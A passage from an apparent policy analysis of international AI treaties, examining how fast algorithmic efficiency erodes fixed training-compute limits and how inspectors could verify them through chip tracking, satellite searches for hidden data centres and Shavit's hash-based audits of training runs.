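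A ten-step task that earns credit only if every step is correct illustrates their argument. A model that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will complete the task in 0.6 per cent of attempts. The completion rate rises to 11 per cent at 80 per cent accuracy per step, and to 60 per cent at 95 per cent accuracy. Scoring only completed tasks therefore makes the skill seem to appear from almost nothing, even though scoring each step would show gradual improvement.

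*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* examines a different distortion, which arises in multiple-choice tests. A model gives each answer a probability, and its score depends on whether the right answer has the highest one. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 30 to 40 per cent but that of one wrong answer from 25 to 45 per cent, it has become better at predicting the correct text but now fails the question. A forecaster would therefore also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change.

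Heim and Koessler accept that some jumps are only apparent, but note that people often care about all-or-nothing results. An attack plan that gets nine of its ten steps right may still fail, so the ability to carry out the whole attack can emerge quickly even if the underlying skill improved steadily. Testers may still get a warning by scoring smaller models on the separate steps. Heim and Koessler caution that finding the right gradual measure is hard, and it has to be done separately for each skill. Hooker cites evidence that coding performance has followed a fairly regular curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while performance on other skills has been erratic.

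### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

The studies above mostly compare models whose developers used similar methods. When methods change, a model trained with less compute can be more capable. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is the stronger model. OpenAI released the two models about six months apart in 2025.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a way to express how much stronger. The authors, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, placed 179 models on a single scale by combining their results on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

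**score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))**

The function σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. A benchmark's slope measures how sharply scores rise with capability. Because different models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, all the capabilities and difficulties can be fitted at once. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09, and GPT-5 at its high-effort setting of 2.65.

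To relate this scale to compute, Ho, Denain and colleagues use a second equation:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here *k* measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the training methods. The estimated value of *k* is 0.168. With methods held fixed, a gain of 0.56, the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, would therefore take e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28 times, as much compute. Estimating *k* from different model families gives multiples from about 16 to about 100. If Epoch's estimate is right, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

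Part of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4.5 comes from reasoning at length before it answers, which uses inference compute rather than training compute. A treaty that limits training compute would not count inference compute. A limit set between the amounts of compute used to train the two models would have reserved GPT-4.5 for the international body and let anyone train GPT-5.

Companies can use very different amounts of training compute to reach similar capability at about the same time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay that gives its author's own views, notes that GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and used around five times as much training compute. If methods improved at that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year. The author doubts that the gap reflects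 real progress in methods. A simpler explanation is that xAI used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI.

Claims that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (2026) was "on trend" are consistent with the example of GPT-5 if the trend is capability over time. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues use, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. A new model can match that trend because its developer used more compute, better methods or both. Testing a compute limit requires plotting the model's capability against its compute, and outsiders usually have only rough estimates of a leading company's compute.

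### How quickly methods improve

Researchers measure progress in training methods by the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A gain of 3x a year means a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute. Published estimates differ in what they compare.

The figure of 3x comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, who fitted a statistical model relating the performance of language models from 2012 to 2023 to their size, amount of data and date. The paper considered only pre-training. On updated data, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5x to 64x. Epoch AI's essay, whose author worked on that paper, reports a serious criticism from the researcher Parker Whitfill that the statistical model assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, progress might have been up to nine times slower.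 Whitfill and two co-authors later also estimated 3x, with an interval from 2x to 40x.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the 2024 estimate with two others that roughly agree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed 4x a year in 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3x from the falling price of using openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gundlach and colleagues studied running models and the 2024 paper studied training them. The 2024 estimate also covers a period before developers began to train models to reason at length, so it is best read as a measure of past progress.

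Ho, Denain and colleagues produced a newer estimate in December 2025 from the equation above. They first estimated *k* at 0.168, using three families of four Llama models each. Within each family, Meta changed the scale but kept the methods and data the same, so differences in capability can be attributed to compute. They then calculated *b* for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. Dividing this by *k* and taking the exponential gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

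The estimate is very sensitive to those twelve Llama models. The original Llama family implies 5x a year, Llama 2 implies 4x and Llama 3.1 implies 20x. When *k* is low, compute contributes less, so more of the improvement is attributed to better methods. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from 1x (no progress) to 50x. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9x.

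A third estimate is higher because it measures how quickly other developers can match a capability that someone has already reached. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher (2025) grouped models from 2023 to 2025 into levels by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each level, he fitted a line over time to the training compute of the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median slope was a 16x reduction in compute per year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

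One of his examples compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher on benchmarks. The drop in compute alone corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 40x a year, though the newer model generates far more text before it answers and costs more to run.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the detailed results in Scher's post included yearly gains as low as 1.2x and as high as 19,400x, which suggests an unreliable method. He also argued that developers of later models train more deliberately for benchmarks, and that reasoning models replace training compute with inference compute. Shah first blamed the result on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, but withdrew the point after Scher removed both and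 still got a median of 16x. Shah agreed that 3x is too low for catching up. Each then predicted how little compute a developer would need to match the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release. Their predictions were similar, with Scher's figure implying a 20x reduction and Shah's about 13x.

### What happens to a fixed limit

Suppose that a dangerous capability requires 10^26 FLOP on the day a treaty is signed, and that the parties set the limit there. The time until a developer can reach the same capability with 10^25 FLOP is:

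**years = 1 / log₁₀(yearly efficiency gain)**

| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho and others, 2024 | 3x | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6x | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Scher, median | 16x | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60x | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

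At every rate in the table, within two years a developer could reach the reserved capability with about a ninth of the permitted compute or less. The parties could agree on a schedule of reductions when they sign, but they would have to choose a rate. At 6x, the limit would fall by a factor of 36 over two years. If the true rate were 3x, the limit would be four times lower than necessary and would bar harmless work. If the true rate were 16x, the limit would be seven times too high, and developers could lawfully train models with the reserved capability.

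The number of possible developers would also grow. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, and that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. With an efficiency gain of 6x a year as well, the same capability would cost about $1 million after two years, not counting staff and failed experiments. Inspectors who began with a few large companies would soon also have to watch universities and small firms.

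These calculations assume that past rates would continue under a treaty, but the treaty itself might slow them. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that some improvements save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. The researchers compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's essay, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at a scale of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Most of the other innovations they tested saved little at any scale. Developers may therefore have gained much of their measured efficiency by training larger models. If a treaty stopped them from doing so, the capability available below the limit might rise more slowly than the table implies.

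The evidence for this is limited. The researchers ran experiments up to 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23, which is a thousand times smaller than the limit in the example. Better training data may also account for much of the progress, and gains from data need not depend on scale in the same way. Epoch AI's essay compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's much later gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same amount of training compute but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The improvement works out at 2x to 5x a year with no increase in scale.

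Access to stronger models also matters, especially for the highest estimates. Scher deliberately includes models trained on the outputs of better ones, because he expects developers to keep doing this wherever they can. If an international authority kept its best models to itself, outsiders would have to develop capabilities beyond the limit without such outputs, probably at closer to the slower rates. The authority would also have to guard the models' outputs, because a company that sells a model's answers gives its rivals material to train on.

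### Capability that the count leaves out

The effect of a compute limit also depends on which compute the parties count. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, and total compute was a reasonable guide to capability. In 2025, Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter described how that had changed.

They argue first that some kinds of training improve capability far more per operation than others. OpenAI's o1, which they believe was built on GPT-4o, received extra training in reasoning that probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. With that training and more time to think, o1 scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, against GPT-4o's 48. On the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark, it scored 95 per cent against 50. They think using the same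 compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. A rule that counts total operations would treat o1 as at most a tenth larger than GPT-4o.

Those figures describe an early stage of reasoning training. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At those rates, a developer that used a tenth as much compute for reasoning training as for pre-training would use equal amounts after about four to seven months. Either the growth must have slowed since, or post-training must have become the larger part of some runs. Epoch AI's 2026 essay reports that companies publish too little about post-training compute to establish a trend, but that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. The essay gives a best guess of 10x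 for the yearly efficiency gain with post-training included, with an 80 per cent range from 2x to 50x.

This weakens the case for counting only pre-training compute. When Heim and Koessler recommended that in 2024, the most fine-tuning compute they knew of for a general model was about 14 per cent of its pre-training compute. Counting post-training as well would now capture more of the training compute, but it would not solve the problem o1 illustrates, because a unit of compute used for reasoning training can add much more capability than a unit used for pre-training.

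Developers can also use compute on one model to improve another. In *distillation*, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Developers can also have a strong model write training text for a weaker one. Epoch AI estimates that generating such text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Developers also train *reward models*, which grade another model's answers during post-training, and the usual count of training compute leaves these out as well.

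According to Epoch AI's essay, distillation lets a developer reproduce an existing capability with less compute, but not surpass the best available teacher. If drafters added the teacher's compute to the student's, almost every distilled model would exceed the limit, including small and harmless ones. If they left it out, a company could spread a reserved model's abilities through students that each complied with the limit. A separate ban on training with the outputs of reserved models would address the problem better, but inspectors would then have to examine training data as well as chips.

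Users can improve a finished model's results without further training by spending more compute on inference. The simplest method is to let the model try many times. If it solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts, the attempts are independent, and the user can recognise a correct solution, then 50 attempts give a success rate of 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. Users can also give the model web search, programming tools or a long document to consult. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's o3, which scored much higher with tools than without them.

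Users must pay for inference each time they run a model, which may restrain someone who wants a capability on a large scale. Shah makes this point about economically useful work. Scher replies that the cost offers little protection against a single serious attack, and cites research in which language models developed working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) for about $24 each.

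*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to monitor chips, lists inference, distillation and low-compute fine-tuning among the main reasons compute thresholds lose their value. All three depend on a strong model that someone has already trained, and a compute limit can still apply to that original training run.

### Hooker's case and the reply

Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the fullest case against compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that no government had given a scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and that the relationship between compute and risk was changing too fast for any fixed number. She cited small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with 22 times as many parameters. In two years, the best score on a public leaderboard among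 models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent.

These comparisons are by model size, which overstates the difference in compute. Training Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 7.2 × 10^23 for the small Llama model, so the gap in compute is about fivefold, not 22-fold. The rise on the leaderboard has the same weakness, because developers were training small models on ever more data. Even so, the Llama model did better with about a fifth of the compute, and Hooker's conclusion does not depend on the larger ratio.

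She also warned that developers would exploit vague definitions. The 2023 US executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as the genetic code of viruses. A developer could avoid it by keeping such sequences below half of the training data. In her view, the lower threshold also covered the wrong models. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without appearing more dangerous than earlier models.

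Heim and Koessler answer Hooker directly. They defend compute as a first filter, while accepting that it is a crude proxy for risk and that thresholds need updating. But they say she misjudges both that role and the laws that already use compute this way. They regard better methods as ordinary progress rather than evasion, and as gradual enough for regulators to follow. They expect any weakening of the link between compute and capability to be slow.

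The data support Hooker's objection to a fixed compute threshold. Every central estimate implies that a threshold loses most of its meaning within a few years, and forecasts from compute are too inaccurate to show at what scale a particular dangerous skill will appear. Heim and Koessler concede most of this, and the data also support their more modest claim that, with similar methods, more compute produces more capable models. Their confidence that the change will be gradual is harder to defend, because OpenAI went from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 in about half a year, less time than a treaty conference would need to adopt a new limit.

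Researchers do not yet know whether the most dangerous models will still be among those trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds by arguing that the leading models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is an exception if Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is correct, though Epoch AI still expected new capabilities to appear mainly near the top of compute spending. Settling the question would require reliable compute figures for the leading models and tests of dangerous skills, but most of the studies rely on public estimates of compute and on general benchmarks, which have flaws.

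Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a yearly ranking. Regulators would score the year's models on an index of several measures, possibly including compute, and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. This suits a regulator with a limited number of inspectors, but it would work badly as the boundary of a reservation. A developer could not know before training where its model would rank, because that depends on what others train in the same year. Also, as the best models improved, a model with a given dangerous capability would drop out of the reserved group, while better methods made it cheaper to train.

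## Studies of whether outsiders can verify a compute limit

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) split verification of a compute limit into three tasks. Inspectors must track new chips from the factory to their owners, find undeclared data centres, and check what the declared chips are doing. The researchers compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus on checking declared chips. They think the search for undeclared data centres is the most likely to fail, because it becomes harder as the compute limit falls. If it fails, inspectors can monitor only the chips that governments declare.

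### Tracking new chips

Koopmanschap and Barten name the few companies that dominate chipmaking. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains how inspectors could use the concentration of chip production. Fewer than two dozen factories can make suitable chips. Inspectors would monitor them, for example with continuous video of key machines, and count the silicon wafers that leave. Each company that cuts, packages or ships the chips would then be responsible for any that went missing. When a chip reached its buyer, inspectors would enter its serial number in a directory of owners. Owners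 would report resales and breakages, and inspectors would check the directory by asking to see a random sample of chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today. A secret factory for advanced chips would be too large and complex to build unnoticed, and if tracking failed, the parties could stop production altogether.

American export controls are a practical test of chip tracking. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the researchers infer the rest because much smuggling goes undetected. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit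 networks, reports that restricted chips still reach China through universities and intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

This is a harsh test, because the Chinese government had not agreed to the controls and no directory recorded who owned each chip. Under a treaty, both governments would require chips to be registered. But the smuggled chips would still be in use when the treaty began, and a directory that records chips only as they leave the factory would not include them.

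For chips already sold, inspectors would have to rely mainly on sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million to China in general and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Inspectors who know a chip's owner may still not know where the chip is.

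The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic in Plan A, its 2026 scenario of an agreement between the United States and China. The group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. A comment quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* says the group also estimated that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power if it began preparing a year before the deal. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which assumes a much larger world stock than today's and does not allow for later detection. The forecasters say their uncertainty is substantial.

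### Finding undeclared data centres

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how analysts find chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images and use them to estimate a site's power. They then account for the site using about 1.3 times as much power in total as its computers do. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the sites Epoch AI had identified held 15 per cent of the world's AI chips, though Epoch AI was looking only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources.

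The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with satellite images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee, and reports discrepancies at both. But Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that analysts can tell AI data centres from other data centres by satellite. Thermal images may at least identify a working data centre, because its temperature changes little between day and night.

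Electricity supply is another clue, since power lines to large sites are visible from space, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) notes. Aluminium smelters use a comparable amount of power, so the paper suggests that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes also checking customs records for important components. A declared site could also contain chips that are missing from its inventory. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) proposes that inspectors compare declared buildings with their plans and look for secret rooms.

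All these clues weaken as a site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling equipment at three sizes of data centre with what is common on other buildings in the United States:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very: only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
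| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Slightly: hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units | Not at all: 43% of commercial buildings have similar equipment |

The number of places to check also grows as smaller data centres are included. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which an inspectorate could plausibly visit. The same study estimated 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Many ordinary businesses also draw a steady 0.1 MW, so electricity records would not single out a data centre of that size.

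Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. This figure rests largely on a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program identified every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test therefore does not show where between 3.2 and 10 MW detection begins to fail.

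Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they depend on this single analysis, that a more thorough search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than they have published. The smallest detectable site could also be larger than the analysis suggests, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding it in a large country. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI's searchers think sites under 100 MW can escape notice. At 10 MW per 10,000 chips, a 100 MW site would hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

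A government that wanted to break a treaty would try to hide the site, and could refuse to release electricity records or to let foreign aircraft fly overhead. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that deliberate concealment could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They say researchers have not studied concealment enough to narrow this range. To find such facilities, inspectors would depend on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, as the IAEA did when it looked for secret nuclear plants.

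### How quickly a hidden site could exceed the limit

A site's size determines how long it would take to exceed a given limit:

**seconds = limit in FLOP / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)**

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its rated 16-bit speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a training run achieves, and 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster. At 40 per cent utilisation, ten thousand H100s would perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^23 a day.

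| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

These times are approximate because lower-precision arithmetic can speed up training and breakdowns slow it down. Shavit assumes full utilisation, which would shorten every time in the table by 60 per cent.

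The owner of an undetected site with 10,000 chips could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP every three days. Inspectors might have noticed the site during construction, but they would have almost no chance of interrupting a particular run once the site was operating. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in a month, and satellite analysts would probably miss it. A treaty with a limit this low would therefore depend on chip tracking to keep unregistered chips out of undetected sites.

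A limit of 10^26 FLOP is easier to police. A site with 10,000 chips would need 290 days to reach it, during which an employee might talk or an analyst might notice the cooling equipment. If outsiders can find every site larger than that, a hidden one could perform at most about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, barely exceeding the limit. If a state concealed 100,000 chips, though, it could exceed the limit in a month, and satellite searches would provide comparable protection only for a limit around 10^27.

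A high limit also permits larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, so a limit of 10^26 FLOP would let anyone train a model with that much compute. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would prohibit this, but someone with 10,000 H100s at a hidden site could match GPT-5's training compute in about six months. Because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, the parties would also have to keep lowering the limit, which would make it harder to police.

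The same arithmetic applies to chips that inspectors cannot trace. If someone brought together the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for, and each was as fast as an H100, the chips could perform more than 10^27 FLOP in a month. However, they probably belong to many owners in many places. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A argues that even a secret project with the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from it. That forecast is about capability, and a project of that size could still break almost any compute limit within weeks.

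### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a chip is, they need to know whether its owner has used it in a prohibited run. They can't learn this by looking at it, because a legal run and an illegal one use the same equipment. Shavit's scheme is the best-known answer, and it works as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip briefly pauses it and copies the model's *weights*, or parameters, from its memory. Each chip usually holds only a portion of them.
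2. The software converts this copy into a *hash*, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Anyone with the original data can recalculate the code, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The software keeps the code where the owner cannot change it.
3. The owner keeps a *training transcript*, which contains the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model at intervals.
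4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. For each hash, the owner supplies the transcript of the run that produced it. On computers that both sides trust, inspectors repeat a few short stretches of the run and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones.
6. If the results agree closely enough, inspectors accept the transcript and calculate the run's total compute from it. They can also examine the training data or test the finished model.

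Inspectors do not have to check every chip, since one chip from an illegal run is enough to expose it. With Shavit's assumptions, the number of inspections each year is approximately:

**inspections = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − s × q)**

Here *p* is the desired chance of catching a violation, and *s* is the share of the owner's chips that the run would occupy if it lasted a year. *q* is the chance that a chip in the run has stored at least one hash during a 30-day inspection period. If each chip records its memory once every ten days on average, *q* is about 0.95.

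If an owner has 100,000 H100s, a run of about 10^25 FLOP would occupy roughly 314 of them for a year at full speed, so *s* is 0.00314. Inspectors would need about 770 inspections a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching it. They would need only 60 for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, but about 24,000, or nearly a quarter of all the chips, for a GPT-3-sized run (3 × 10^23 FLOP). Low limits are therefore harder to enforce, even when every chip is on record.

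Shavit assumed a worldwide total of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. He calculated that about 232 inspectors could detect runs of 10^25 FLOP if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Detecting runs of 10^24 FLOP by the same method would take more than 2,000 inspectors.

The scheme would usually expose a violation only after it had happened. Weights that the software copied before a run reached the limit are not evidence of a violation, so Shavit calculates the odds of catching, within a month of its end, a run that continues to twice the limit. By then, the owner could have copied the finished model. To intervene earlier, inspectors would have to apply a stricter threshold than the treaty's and check chips continuously.

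Nobody has a proven way to stop an owner from inventing a false transcript that matches the stored hash, and researchers have fooled earlier versions of the re-running test. The software also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips, and inspectors could vouch only for the rest. Many older chips lack the security features he requires.

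More recent designs try to avoid relying on the chip's own software. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes devices that record the traffic between chips and a secure environment for analysing it, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) think that states could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they invested seriously in new verification equipment.

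A commentary in War on the Rocks considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare training runs above a certain size in advance. It argues that each additional check may reveal strategically valuable information, while attempts to protect that information leave doubts that opponents of the agreement can exploit. Shavit's hashes and shared computers would reduce this exposure because inspectors would not read the raw training data, but the two governments would still have to agree on computers they both trusted.

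### Chip counts, speed limits and total compute

A limit on the number of chips is the most direct to check, because inspectors can count the chips at a site and compare their serial numbers with the directory before any training begins. But a fixed number of chips permits more computing as chips improve, so the treaty would have to state the limit in H100-equivalents.

To check a limit on speed, inspectors would multiply the number of each type of chip by its rated speed. They would also need to examine the cables and network switches, because a treaty has to define which chips belong to the same cluster. Neither kind of limit requires inspectors to know what the owner is computing, but for the same reason both also restrict companies that only run existing AI models.

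Total compute is closer to what the treaty is meant to limit, but inspectors cannot observe it directly. They need records of how long the chips ran and which computations went into the same model. The records must also be complete, which requires inspectors to know about every chip that could have contributed.

A treaty can use cluster size to decide where inspectors need such records. At 40 per cent utilisation, reaching 10^24 FLOP in a year takes about 80 H100s, 10^25 takes 800, 10^26 takes 8,000 and 10^27 takes 80,000. An owner with fewer chips than that, working alone, could not exceed the corresponding limit within a year. Inspectors could leave most university clusters alone under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but would have to examine many of them under a limit of 10^24. Some treaty drafts therefore set thresholds for both total compute and cluster size.

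### Divided runs and dispersed training

A developer might report one long training run as several shorter ones, each below the limit. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce. A run that secretly continued an earlier one would start from trained weights and fail this check. But fine-tuning also starts from trained weights, so a treaty that permitted it would need an exception. Inspectors would then have to add the compute used for fine-tuning to the model's earlier total.

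Several owners might also split a run, each using only a small share of its chips. Shavit suggests treating all owners as one and sampling from all the world's chips. This takes many more inspections, and he thinks it is probably practical only for the largest runs.

An owner might declare training as inference or as scientific computing. Inspectors could compare copies of a model's weights from different dates, because training changes the weights and inference does not. Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison, since a model generates many answers during training and some chips may only generate answers. Unusual declarations can also raise suspicion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) gives the example of a major AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

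Training spread over many sites is a more serious problem for satellite searches. Chips in an ordinary run constantly exchange updates, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. In *decentralised training*, groups of chips in different places each work on a copy of the model and combine their results less often. Companies have lawful reasons to want this, including that it can be hard to get enough electricity at one site. The method wastes some compute because the copies diverge between exchanges.

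In 2024, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warned that developers might use decentralized training to hide the scale of their work from governments. The essay noted that nobody knew how many sites a run could span or whether different types of chip could work together. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that the hardware to train over many small sites would be cheap at the lowest limits under discussion but would cost billions of dollars at 10^26 FLOP. The estimate comes from a simulation that extends published experiments to larger scales.

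Dispersed sites would be too small for satellite analysts to recognise, but they would still need chips and staff. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip to remain useful when developers use relatively small clusters. Rahman also recommends financial investigations and a registration rule that covers a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Enforcement would depend mainly on knowing who has the chips, both for small hidden sites and at a low limit.

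### Whether a frontier run costs too much to hide

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that secret large-scale training is unlikely because it costs so much. Transformer argued that it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and lying to its government about it when there is a good chance it would eventually be caught. An expensive project involves suppliers, employees and auditors, any of whom might reveal it.

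The argument is much weaker at low limits. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million, which implies $7 million for 10^25 and $700,000 for 10^24. Many companies and universities could afford the smaller sums. A secret project might have to buy its chips instead, and Rahman's costings imply about $50,000 per installed H100. Ten thousand would cost around $500 million before the building and electricity, but the owner could spread that cost over many runs.

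Transformer was also discussing companies that deceive their own regulator. In a treaty between rivals, the government itself may cheat, and it can pay from a secret budget and order companies to cooperate. A state that already runs secret weapons programmes could afford $500 million. It might not have trouble getting 10,000 chips either, since Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the number smuggled into China is 29 times that.

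Cost is a better protection for a limit of 10^27 FLOP. To exceed that limit in a year, a state would need about 80,000 H100s, which would cost roughly $4 billion and draw about 80 MW. A large state could still pay for this, but for the whole year it would have to hide a site near the upper end of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out.

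## What capability tests can and cannot establish

Under a capability criterion, inspectors would test a model instead of adding up the operations used to train it. A state could evade this rule with a hidden data centre, just as it could evade a compute limit, because inspectors cannot test a model they don't know exists. For models they do know about, the rule can be no more reliable than the tests.

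### From a threat scenario to a score

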